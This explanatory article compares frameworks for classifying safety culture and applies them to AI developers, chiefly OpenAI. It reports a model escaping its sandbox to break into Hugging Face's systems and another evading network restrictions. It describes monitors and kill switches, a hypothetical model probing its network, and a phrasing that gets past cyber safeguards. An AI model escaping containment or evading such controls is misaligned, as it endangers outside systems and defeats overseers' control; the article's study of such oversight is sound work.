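# Safety cultures inside AI companies and how to classify them

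## What safety culture means and how AI companies organise safety work

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions and habits that determine how an organisation notices, discusses and acts on danger. The term comes from the nuclear industry, where the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The industry adopted the term without agreeing on its meaning, so INSAG set out to define it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). That report defined safety culture as the characteristics of an organisation and the attitudes of its people that put nuclear plant safety above other aims, so that safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance". The IAEA later extended the definition to protection and safety in general; the 2016 wording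 appears in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019).

INSAG used "safety culture" to mean something good, so in its sense a plant that puts output first has no safety culture. A more neutral sense is better for comparing companies, in which every organisation has a safety culture, whether good or bad.

INSAG expected managers to reply that they did all this already, so it added signs an inspector could look for. One is a written company policy that puts safety above production schedules when the two conflict. Another is an independent internal unit that monitors safety practice and reports to senior management. An inspector could also check whether managers base rewards on output alone, or punish mistakes in a way that teaches people to hide them. INSAG also warned that good procedures are not enough if staff follow them mechanically.

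The case for applying the idea of safety culture to AI developers starts from the fact that a model's design only partly determines what happens when people use it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives the example of software that predicts crime. Engineers can correct the model for bias, but police who already patrol one district too heavily will go on making more arrests there, and those arrests become training data for the next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that poor governance at the companies with the most capable models can lead to harm even if the company never releases the model. Both works give reasons to look at the organisation as well as the model, but neither measures how much culture contributes to accidents.

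### Culture, climate and written policy

Most accounts of culture in the safety literature rely on Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at MIT. Schein (2010), in *The Three Levels of Culture*, divides a group's culture into three levels by how hard each is to see. Artifacts are what a visitor can observe, such as offices, rituals, behaviour, organisation charts and the published list of values. Espoused values, which members will state if asked, are harder to see. Basic assumptions are the hardest to see, and members take them so much for granted that a colleague who questions one seems foreign or crazy.

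Assumptions form through repeated success. Schein imagines a young company with falling sales, where a manager proposes more advertising. At first this is only her opinion, but if sales recover and advertising works again the next time, people gradually forget it was only an opinion. The same process can make an organisation less safe. An IAEA leaflet describes organisations that played down a risk because "nothing has happened", and so drifted towards a severe event.

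The IAEA's *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002) applies the three levels to a plant. The safety policy statement is an artifact, "Safety is the top priority" is an espoused value, and "Risks have to be taken to achieve targets" is a basic assumption. One plant can have all three at once. When staff take risks that the stated values forbid, the mismatch suggests that an underlying assumption is guiding them.

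This also separates culture from safety climate and written policy, which people often confuse with it. Safety climate is what employees say in surveys at a given time about how much safety counts at their company. Schein places climate among the artifacts, as a product of the culture. It can change within a month, for instance after a round of dismissals, while the underlying assumptions stay the same. Written policy is evidence of what leaders want others to believe about the company, and perhaps of what they believe themselves. A developer could publish a strict policy and get good survey results while everyone at the company takes it for granted that the launch date will hold.

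Uncovering a group's assumptions requires talking with its members. *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* (Schein, 2014) describes a consultant who asks groups of workers which rules matter, when it is acceptable to break them, and why. The answer to the last question is the useful one. For example, workers in New York manholes had left off their safety glasses on a hot day because the lenses steamed up and they couldn't see.

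A gap between levels appeared at OpenAI in 2026. Its stated policy was to match safeguards to its models' abilities, and its researchers tested models in sandboxes, computing environments that models are not supposed to be able to escape. In July an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened network restrictions, cut standing privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). These weaknesses had existed while the policy was in place. In November the company concluded that it could not rely on sandboxing alone to restrain a highly capable model, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The assumption linking the policy to the practice seems to have been that the sandbox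 would contain the model.

That reading is an inference from what the company said afterwards. From outside, a shared assumption looks much like an ordinary engineering mistake. Telling them apart would require knowing whether anyone had doubted the sandbox before July and how their colleagues responded.

Schein doubted that a whole company can have a single safety culture. He argued that executives tend to judge safety by the absence of scandal and by injury statistics, while engineers want as many technical defences as the budget allows and operators want enough trained people to deal with surprises. An AI developer plausibly has similar divisions between its executives, the researchers who build models and the staff who test and monitor them. An employee who describes "the culture" may therefore be describing only the culture of their own group.

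### Safety frameworks

An AI developer's best-known written policy is its safety framework, a public document that sets out which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Sixteen companies committed to such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

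A framework sets thresholds by describing capabilities that would make severe harm more likely. The developer tests its models for these capabilities and promises extra protection once a model has one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known weapon. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI commits to not releasing a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Tests can show what a model can do, but deciding whether safeguards are sufficient also requires someone to judge how much remaining risk is acceptable.

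METR found commitments on deployment safeguards and on accountability in all twelve policies. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, only xAI's policy lacked conditions for halting development. It also lacked commitments on how often to test models and on drawing out their full abilities during tests. The wording also differs in strength. Meta wrote that it would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk, while xAI's document describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

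These counts reflect one point in time. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and OpenAI was rewriting its own in August 2026, according to *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* in the Indian newspaper The Free Press Journal.

Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but some of their content is now required by law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI responded to both with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it announced in May 2026 and presented as an explanation of how its practices align with the law (OpenAI, 2026). The company uses this document as its public summary for the European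 code and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

In Schein's terms, these are all espoused values. Readers can learn from a framework what a company has promised, but not whether anyone there listens when a tester reports bad news.

### Who does the safety work and what they can decide

A safety team is any group at an AI company whose main job is to find, measure or reduce dangers from the company's models. The names of these teams change often and differ between developers, but their work falls into a few kinds. OpenAI is the example here.

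**Alignment research** tries to make models do what people intend. It affects releases mainly by providing evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it used smaller ones to gather more evidence of alignment, so the researchers' results affected whether the largest run could start. None of the OpenAI rules described here gives alignment researchers a separate vote on release.

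**Dangerous-capability testing** establishes whether a model has reached a threshold in the framework. Testers decide how to test, within limits of time and computing power, and report what they find. OpenAI created a Preparedness team for this work along with its first framework in December 2023, according to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it still exists.

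**Misuse safeguards** at OpenAI belong to its platform safety teams. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) made these teams responsible for writing usage policies, monitoring how people use the models and taking enforcement action. They therefore have authority over customers, but they influence the next model only as advisers, by passing on what they learn to teams that work earlier in development.

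**Security** staff protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and, increasingly, stop the model from harming other people's computers. They can have considerable power to stop work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI halted research workloads in which models could run code or reach the internet, and assessed each one before letting it resume. Likely breaches of critical security boundaries go to OpenAI's security, safety and research teams together, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't clear it.

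**Policy** staff deal with governments, work out what new laws require of the company, and advise its leaders. Their advice has the most influence where the law sets a firm duty, because leaders can't then treat it as one consideration among several.

An **internal review body** sits above these teams. At OpenAI it is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group approves the accounts of how a model might cause severe harm, evaluates risk levels and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves the final decision with the company's leadership, which can accept or reject the group's advice.

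The last layer is **board oversight**. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees major releases. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee, with the full board, could delay a release until the company had addressed a safety concern. At Anthropic, a separate trust helps choose the directors. A board is the only one of these bodies that can overrule the chief executive, but it relies heavily on the chief executive's staff for information.

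Reporting lines matter as much as formal powers. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety department under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the change would give safety engineers a say during model development and product design as well as at launch. His argument is reasonable because objections are easier to act on early in a project. Glaese also used her position to hold work back. In August she told reporters that staff could not proceed with their workloads until training runs met the new requirements, however long that took, according to *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* in the Indian outlet Business Today.

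Safety work loses independence when it shares an executive with research, who can then settle conflicts between the two before anybody more senior hears of them. INSAG wanted the unit that oversees safety to report to senior management with a standing equal to that of the other main functions.

### One model from training to release

A hypothetical developer trains a model called Heron under rules like those OpenAI had described by late 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, divides a model's life into research, when the model stays in a sandbox; internal deployment, when the company's staff use it; and external deployment, when outsiders use it.

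The first chance to object comes before training, when the company decides which dangers to test for. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's list also includes harmful manipulation and misalignment. If one of Heron's testers worried about manipulation, she could point to an existing threshold at Google DeepMind. At OpenAI, she could appeal to the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers manipulation, or try to persuade the Safety Advisory Group to add it to the Preparedness Framework. If the group delays its answer, training can start without anyone having to reject her concern.

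Ten days into reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, Heron begins to probe the network around it. Detectors, which monitor the model's internal activity at every step, flag the behaviour, and automated investigators review its actions. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and if they can't, they should pause the run. The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. OpenAI can also cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, through a system called Control Room. IT之家 explained that the system works even if a research project has not built its own off switch.

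As written, the rule is strong because doubt is enough to stop the work. Its weak point is that the research team helps judge whether an alert is false, and researchers in the middle of an expensive run have reasons to favour an innocent explanation. As a result, nobody may give the order to stop, however quickly it could be carried out. Still, after a model in training got past its network restrictions in September 2026, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

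Suppose Heron's run resumes and the testers take over. They find that it can carry out most steps of a serious cyber attack, which puts it just short of the High threshold, but the result depends on how hard they try to draw the ability out. They ask for three more weeks, but the launch is in two. This is probably the point where a concern is easiest to lose without anyone suppressing it. If the test ends on schedule, the score stays below the threshold and the advisory group receives an accurate but incomplete report. Only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR examined included a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities.

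Meanwhile the company's own staff may already be using Heron. During internal deployment, OpenAI employees can give a model access to the wider internet, their Slack messages, the company's code and its internal systems. This raises the risk before any customer has used the model, and the company relies on real-time monitoring and the model's own alignment to contain it. An engineer who notices Heron working around a restriction can report it. But Heron is now doing useful work for her colleagues, and they would lose that help during a pause.

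Before the release decision, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends, for example, that only vetted customers get Heron's cyber abilities. The leadership has the authority to accept this recommendation or openly reject it. If it decides that lighter safeguards are sufficient, it can release the model more widely. The board committee can still step in if someone tells its members about the disagreement. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments in which a team must present evidence that a model is safe enough to proceed, and it accepts that this will slow releases. Safety cases make it harder to overrule a concern quietly because the objection and the reply should both be in writing.

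After release, the platform safety teams monitor how people use Heron. If customers get around its safeguards, these teams can block their accounts and change the usage policy. Withdrawing the model is a much bigger step, with paying customers and revenue at stake, and the teams have to make the case for it to the leaders who approved the launch.

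## Schemes for classifying safety cultures

The written rules for Heron's release allowed a tester's warning to reach the board or to stop at her manager. Researchers who study accidents in aviation, medicine and the oil industry have tried to classify organisations by what their people usually do with such a warning. Ron Westrum, an American sociologist, divided organisations into three types. Patrick Hudson, a psychologist at Leiden University, and his colleagues extended these into a five-step ladder. The British psychologist James Reason instead listed the components that a safe culture needs.

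### Westrum's three types

Westrum drew up his typology in 1988 and published its best-known version in 2004. He started from what an organisation's leaders care about most. In a pathological organisation they care about their own power and glory. In a bureaucratic one they care about rules, positions and departmental territory, and in a generative one about the mission. Staff learn from promotions, budgets and punishments what their leaders want, and most of them adjust. Westrum expected six features to vary together as a result. The web developer Bjarnason (2021) reproduces them on his blog:

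| Feature | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Low | Modest | High |
| Messengers with bad news | Leaders "shoot" them | Leaders neglect them | Leaders train them |
| Responsibility | People shirk it | People keep it narrow | People share the risks |
| Links between departments | Leaders discourage them | Leaders tolerate them | Leaders encourage them |
| Response to failure | Scapegoating | Justice | Inquiry |
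| Response to new ideas | Leaders crush them | New ideas lead to problems | Staff put them into practice |

The middle column describes inattention more than malice. Nobody in a bureaucratic organisation punishes the messenger, but the message waits in a queue or gets no further than one department, whose staff think problems elsewhere are none of their business. "Justice" is probably in this column, although it sounds like praise, because an inquiry into who broke which rule can reach a fair verdict without fixing the cause of the failure.

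Westrum had two reasons for judging a culture by how information flows through it. First, communication failures occur in many major accidents. On 11 September 2001 the New York police knew that the north tower of the World Trade Center was about to collapse, but they didn't get the warning to the firefighters inside. Second, the way people handle information is a good indicator of how they behave in other ways. A manager who uses facts as weapons against rivals will probably also discourage cooperation and look for scapegoats, because all three come from the same preoccupation. The handling of news, especially bad news, is therefore the most useful thing to observe if an observer can choose only one.

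Westrum meant more by "flow" than the volume of information. DORA's *generative organizational culture*, a page from a Google programme that studies how software teams perform, lists his three characteristics of good information: it answers the questions its receiver needs answered, it arrives in time, and the receiver can use it in the form it comes in. A 200-page test report that reaches executives an hour before the launch meeting may contain every relevant fact but still be too late and too long for them to use.

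Good information flow helps an organisation reach its goals, whatever they are, and Westrum accepted that safety may not be the most important of them. He thought generative organisations were probably safer, since the conditions that help information to flow also tend to help safety, but he regarded this as a statistical tendency with many exceptions. This limitation matters a good deal for AI companies. A developer's staff could talk freely, share risks, investigate every failure and agree that they must build very powerful AI before anyone else does. The company could then do well on every row of the table while taking enormous risks that all its staff knew about. DORA describes generative organisations as "performance oriented", and performance can mean shipping software quickly.

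### The five-step ladder

Hudson worked on safety in the oil and gas industry, much of the time with Shell. With Dianne Parker, Matthew Lawrie and others, and with Westrum's help, he added a step on each side of Westrum's middle type. He usually called the middle type "calculative" because people at that step justify safety by calculation. The resulting maturity ladder has five steps: pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive and generative.

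Hudson's *Safety Management and Safety Culture* sums up each step in a motto, but only the reactive motto mentions accidents. His *Safety Culture - Theory and Practice* (1999), written for oil and gas companies, describes all five steps in detail and is the best guide to what people at the other four steps would do after an accident.

| Step | Hudson's motto | After an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological | "who cares as long as we're not caught" | Managers deny that anything is wrong and punish or blame the workers |
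| Reactive | "Safety is important, we do a lot every time we have an accident" | Managers hold individuals responsible and rewrite procedures to prevent the same accident |
| Calculative | "we have systems in place to manage all hazards" | Staff add the event to the statistics, action comes late, and managers struggle to admit that a remedy may fail |
| Proactive | "we work on the problems that we still find" | Managers discuss accidents and near misses with staff, who want to know why they happened |
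| Generative | "safety is how we do business round here" | Staff identify the failures in the system, and managers fix them and pass the lesson to other sites |

The Energy Institute, a professional body that publishes tools based on the ladder, describes the steps in *What is safety culture?* by what employees think it means to do a good job. In a pathological organisation, it means hiding safety concerns and keeping production going. In a calculative organisation, it means following all the rules, even those so awkward that they cause mistakes. In a generative organisation, employees think that improving the rules is part of the job. This description is useful because it allows for decent, hard-working people at every step.

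The calculative step is the most important to understand because an AI developer with a safety framework has at least the outward features of it. Hudson considered formal safety systems necessary and noted that calculative organisations can have impressive safety records. But he would not yet call theirs a true safety culture, because they still add safety to the work. In his example, while Shell was designing its system for managing hazards, some people argued that good enough management would make plans for recovering from a failure unnecessary. Hudson came to see that attitude as calculative at best. Relying on a sandbox to contain a capable model, as OpenAI did until the Hugging Face attack, looks like a similar mistake.

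Generative organisations, at the top of the ladder, differ from the others partly in their mood, which Hudson calls chronic unease. After a long run without accidents, people there suspect that the next problem will be one they haven't met before.

Two details of Hudson's longer description conflict with common ways of judging AI companies. First, a generative organisation has only a small safety department, which advises managers while everyone else does safety work as part of their ordinary jobs. The size of a company's safety team is therefore weak evidence by itself. A small team could belong to a company at the top of the ladder or to one that doesn't care, and if the team is closed, other staff may have taken over the work or the work may have stopped. Second, the proactive organisation puts safety above production and ends up with conflicting goals, while the generative one treats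 the two as equal. INSAG, by contrast, wanted a written policy that put safety first. Hudson's reasoning seems to be that an organisation which has built safety into its production rarely has to choose between them. That may be true of a well-run oil platform, but it is harder to believe of a company that is racing to release a new kind of model before anyone understands its dangers.

### Reason's components

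*Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) addresses what a safe culture consists of and how a manager could build one. It begins with an **informed culture**, in which the people who manage and operate a system know the current human, technical and organisational factors that determine its safety. Reason regarded this as a safety culture in most important respects.

He argues that managers in industries with strong defences have to learn from near misses and small errors, because serious accidents are too rare to teach them much. Often only the people responsible for these errors and near misses know about them. An informed culture therefore depends on a **reporting culture**, in which people admit errors and point out hazards because they expect to be heard and not punished. Whether they trust the organisation enough to do so depends on how it handles blame, so a reporting culture in turn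 depends on a **just culture**, in which everyone understands which behaviour is acceptable and which is not.

A just culture differs from a "no blame" culture, which Reason rejected because staff usually know who the habitual rule-breakers are and lose respect for managers who let them carry on. To show how hard it is to draw the line between blameworthy and blameless acts, he takes two cases from the safety consultant David Marx and adds a third. In each, a technician inspects an aircraft at night and misses a crack in the fuselage. The first technician wheels out a work stand and sets up bright lights. The second can't be bothered and walks underneath with a torch. The third is on a short-handed shift, and the aircraft is about to leave. He finds that the stand is broken and there are no strong lights, so he uses a torch too.

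The outcome is the same each time, and the second and third technicians both broke the company's procedure, but Reason blames only the second. The third was trying to carry out a safety check without everything he needed, and the company was responsible for the shortage. An AI tester who runs half an evaluation because the company gave her half the computing time it required is in much the same position. If her managers discipline her when the model later fails, her colleagues will learn to keep quiet about their own shortened tests.

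The last two components of the list, which Hudson reproduces from Reason's 1997 book, are a **flexible culture** and a **learning culture**. An organization with a flexible culture can shift from its usual hierarchy to a flatter structure. One with a learning culture is willing and able to draw the right conclusions from its safety information, and willing to carry out major reforms when it needs them.

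Because Reason's list has separate parts, it can describe a company that is strong in some and weak in others. Staff at a developer might trust and use a reporting channel while its leaders do nothing with the reports. In Reason's terms, the developer has a reporting culture without a learning culture. Placing it on a single step of the ladder would hide this difference.

Reason's list also helps explain why Westrum uses "justice" for the middle column. Reason holds that fairness makes people willing to talk after a failure, while in Westrum's scheme a bureaucratic organisation stops at fairness and doesn't investigate further. A company could reasonably want both fairness and investigation, first making a fair decision about individuals and then taking longer to investigate everything else.

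### Applying the schemes to AI developers

Some recent work on AI adopts these older categories. Brundage and colleagues set out the five-step ladder in an appendix to their January 2026 paper on auditing AI companies. They tell auditors to check whether a company has a culture of looking for latent faults (weaknesses that have not yet caused harm), as well as the right policies. In effect, this is a check on whether the company has moved past the calculative step.

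To find out whether people look for latent faults, an auditor would need something like a list of the problems staff discovered before anything went wrong, with the dates of each discovery and repair. The access to governance records and staff interviews that the paper recommends would let auditors compile one. The paper also treats safety culture as one of the slower-changing parts of a company, suited to occasional deep assessment, and leaves the parts that change daily to automated checks. Occasional assessment is sensible for shared assumptions, which take years to form, but riskier for the other things an auditor would look at, such as who can stop a launch, because a reorganisation can change those within a day.

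Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, classify the organisational failings behind disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, then apply the categories to AI. One category is poor perception of risk. For example, a health-care model used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. Its developers worried about bias but missed that less had been spent on equally ill Black patients. Another category is incentives. Under commercial pressure, Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem had already worked in a military tanker, although it differed in important ways on the airliner.

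The same authors list warning signs that they believe people in information technology will recognise, among them "no bad news" cultures, permanent rush and weak internal controls. Because one developer could show all of these failings or none, they work better as a checklist than as a typology of companies. The authors also set aside speculative dangers from future AI, which are a large part of what safety teams at the biggest developers work on. Still, a category such as "no bad news" applies whatever danger the news is about.

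Several groups also publish scores for AI developers, but a score ranks companies without describing how they differ.

### A fault found two days before launch

Suppose Heron is two days from release. The company has decided to reserve Heron's cyber abilities for vetted customers. A tester discovers that an odd phrasing gets requests past the restriction, so anyone could get Heron's help with a cyberattack.

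In a pathological company, the tester's manager first asks who else knows about her finding. He tells her to leave it out of her written report, and Heron launches on time. Westrum calls this suppression. The tester may keep her job, but she and the colleagues she complains to learn that managers don't want such findings reported.

At a reactive company, the manager agrees that the fault would be serious if anyone used it, but the launch goes ahead because nobody has. Three weeks later, a criminal group finds the phrasing that triggers it. Engineers work through the weekend, the chief executive apologises, and every later model must pass a test for that phrasing, but the next model fails in some other way.

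In a calculative company, the tester fills in a form, gives the fault a severity score and sends the form to a review group. Nobody hides anything or breaks a rule, but the group may not meet until the day after the launch. If it does meet in time, it may conclude that Heron meets every requirement, because the framework sets thresholds for what a model can do but none for this kind of fault. An engineer might still block the particular phrasing, which Westrum would call a local fix.

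In a proactive company, the manager phones the safeguards team that afternoon. The team holds back the cyber features and starts looking for similar phrasings. This annoys the product team, which has promised those features to a large customer, and an executive has to settle the argument. She sides with the safeguards team, even though doing so is somewhat to her disadvantage.

In a generative company, the tester can halt the launch herself or reach someone who will do it within the hour, and the product team helps. Staff also check the company's older models for the same gap and repair any that have it, which is a global fix. Then they ask why their tests found such a basic fault only two days before release, and the answer may change how they plan the next model.

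An outsider could not identify the type of company from the launch date alone, because a calculative company delays if the severity score is high enough, and a generative one might launch on time with the cyber features switched off. The companies differ in the route the tester's message took and in how much they changed besides the one fault. The pathological company is the hardest to detect because it looks the same as a company with no fault until somebody exploits the fault or an employee talks.

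### Objections to classifying cultures

Schein's doubt that a whole company can have one safety culture applies to all of these schemes. Even departments that do the same kind of work can differ widely. When the management researcher Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital departments, the one with the most reported errors had about ten times as many as the one with the fewest, and reports were more common where the nursing supervisor encouraged openness. (Some departments may also have made more errors, so the figure doesn't measure openness alone.)

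The label can instead apply to a unit or a single episode, and Westrum applied his types to hospital units and a ship's crew. This answers most of the objection, but units depend on the organisation around them. Westrum studied a highly generative naval laboratory that the rest of the service came to mock. A few people at the top also decide whether to release a model, and an open testing team can't do much if those people behave bureaucratically. It makes sense to classify the group that made the decision and to identify that group.

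The ladder also suggests that organisations move in one direction, one step at a time. Hudson thought that an organisation cannot skip a step, because a proactive organisation uses the systems of a calculative one and so must acquire them first. This follows from how he defined the steps. Showing that real organisations develop this way would require tracing the histories of many of them.

Hudson said organisations can also slip back down the steps. This happens when a committed manager leaves, when a failure sends people back to older methods, and above all after success, because managers conclude they have solved the problem. He added that people inside may not notice the decline. Every organisation above the lowest step says it values safety, and it can keep saying so while its practices get worse.

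Hudson's ladder may not fit AI companies. It describes old industries, where the law usually forced the first steps. Hudson also thought that small organisations probably find the advanced steps easier, and that large ones become heavily bureaucratic unless they work against it. An AI developer might therefore begin near the top of the ladder, as a few dozen people who tell each other everything, and move down as it grows to thousands of staff and acquires forms and committees. When such a company adopts a new review procedure, an observer can't tell from the ladder whether this is progress or decline. The ladder's five descriptions are still useful without the order, but managers can then no longer use them to decide what to do next, which is what Hudson wanted them for.

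A third worry is that people may apply a label instead of investigating. If a company is called pathological only because it buried a report, the label cannot explain why the report was buried. *Returning to the roots of culture* (Edwards, Davey and Armstrong, 2013) also describes a lack of agreement about the nature of safety culture. Companies are also poor judges of themselves. Bjarnason claims, without offering data, that most pathological organisations believe they are generative, or at least bureaucratic and improving. This fits Hudson's remark about organisations that still profess values they no longer act on.

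In defence of the labels, people have used them for real assessments. The Energy Institute's *HSE 205 Understanding your HSE culture (version 5)* (2021) is a tool for measuring a culture against the ladder. Hudson wrote in 1999 that his detailed descriptions had reliably distinguished oil and gas companies from one another, though he gave no figures for this in that paper. Even a reliable assessment can become less useful once the people being assessed know which answers the assessor wants.

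If investors and regulators begin to reward AI companies for looking generative, some will probably improve their appearance at the expense of safety. Reason describes a similar problem in the Royal Navy in the later nineteenth century, when it had no major war to fight and a great many sailors with too little to do. Captains began to compete for the shiniest ship, and the winners were promoted. Crews took watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they no longer kept out water. The best protection is to collect the events first and choose the label afterwards, and to use no label if the events point to different ones.

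### Five questions to put to each company

Comparing AI companies therefore requires questions about events. The selection of the following five is original to this reference, although each question comes from something that Westrum, Reason or both thought important.

1. What happened to those who raised a concern? This is Westrum's row on messengers, and it also tests whether Reason's reporting and just cultures exist. Dismissal is only one possible answer. A promotion, a polite silence or a transfer to another team would each point to a different type.
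2. Who could stop work? Westrum contrasted organisations whose people share responsibility with those where each department minds its own part. He also observed that people tend to stop thinking about a problem once they believe they can't act on it. Managers of the space shuttle Columbia felt they could do nothing about damage in flight, and made little effort to get photographs of it. Reason's flexible culture, which can loosen its hierarchy when it has to, bears on the same question.
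3. What did the company do about known hazards before a failure? Reason thought this was the crucial difference between cultures, because any complex system has weaknesses that nobody has noticed. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed in 1995, its London managers saw that tens of millions of pounds in the Singapore office's dealings were unaccounted for. The group treasurer later admitted that there was no excuse for not dealing with it first, "but there was always something else more pressing".
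4. What followed the failure? Westrum's three answers are scapegoating, justice and inquiry, and Reason's learning culture adds the demand that something should change. A company that repairs only the fault that caused the trouble has done less than one that looks for the same fault elsewhere.
5. Who was told, and how soon? This covers Westrum's links between departments and his requirement that information arrive in time, along with Reason's informed culture. For an AI developer the list of people who need to know extends to the board, regulators and sometimes the public.

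The table omits two of Westrum's rows, cooperation and the response to new ideas. Cooperation is hard to judge from outside a company. The response to new ideas is a poor test of safety culture at companies that exist to produce them, since an AI developer may welcome every proposal to make a model more capable and still ignore proposals to make it safer.

The answers to all five questions depend on what has become known, which is a particular problem for the first. If nobody at a company has ever suffered for raising a concern, its leaders may listen, or its staff may have decided long ago that speaking up was pointless. Among the hospital departments Edmondson studied, those with more reported errors may have been the better places to work. Similarly, a developer with many known disputes about safety may have a healthier culture than one with none.

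## What ratings, interviews and audits show about AI developers

The five questions are hard to answer from outside because most of the relevant events happen in private. Some researchers score what AI developers publish, and others interview people who do safety work. A third group wants auditors to go into the companies and read the records. These methods can lead to very different assessments of the same company. xAI, for example, has the second-best culture score of twelve developers in one rating but fails on governance in another.

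### Scoring the published frameworks

SaferAI is a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. In December 2025 its researchers published scores for the safety frameworks of twelve developers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria form four groups of equal weight, which cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process. Culture belongs to the governance group and has three criteria:

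- **Tone from the top:** the framework contains language that makes clear the company's strong commitment to managing the risks of its models.
- **Risk culture:** the company commits to building one, or describes things that contribute to one, such as risk training and safety drills.
- **Speak-up culture:** the framework includes clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment that employees can speak up when the company breaks its own rules.

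For each criterion, a scorer looks for relevant passages in the framework and chooses one of seven values. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%. A bare acknowledgement gets 10%, partial treatment with few details gets 25%, and a structured approach with important gaps gets 50%. Thorough treatment gets 75%, excellent treatment 90% and exemplary treatment 100%. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher first scored all the governance criteria, and two others then reviewed the scores. The team published the quotations and reasoning behind each score so that readers can check them.

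Anthropic's culture score, for example, is based on the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Anthropic got 50% for tone because it had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and 50% for risk culture because it required regular training in information security.

Its speak-up score was 90%. Staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees it. The company promised to protect them from retaliation and to give them a way to report to the board if the report concerned that officer. It also promised not to impose contracts that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. The three criteria count equally, so the culture score is (50 + 50 + 90) ÷ 3, or 63%.

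The half marks for risk culture seem generous. Security training is useful for protecting a company's secrets, but it is little evidence of whether a tester would challenge a launch date.

| Developer | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture | Culture score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% | 34% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% | 16% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 47% | 24% |
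| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% | 37% | 16% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 32% | 18% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% | 33% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% | 20% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 10% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 7% | 8% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 21% |

The overall scores barely measure culture. It makes up a tenth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total, so it counts for only 2.5% overall. Anthropic's 63% for culture contributes about 1.6 points to its overall 34%. This is why OpenAI comes second overall but sixth on culture, and why xAI's high culture score adds little to its total.

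Eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or lower on risk culture. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, because its framework describes regular safety drills and interviews with engineering teams about early signs of risk. On speak-up culture, four companies scored 75% or more and seven scored 10% or less. (The paper's text gives eight companies in the lower group, but its table of scores has seven.) A company that copied the best provision on each of the three criteria would score 72%, so even the leaders could improve by adopting provisions from the others.

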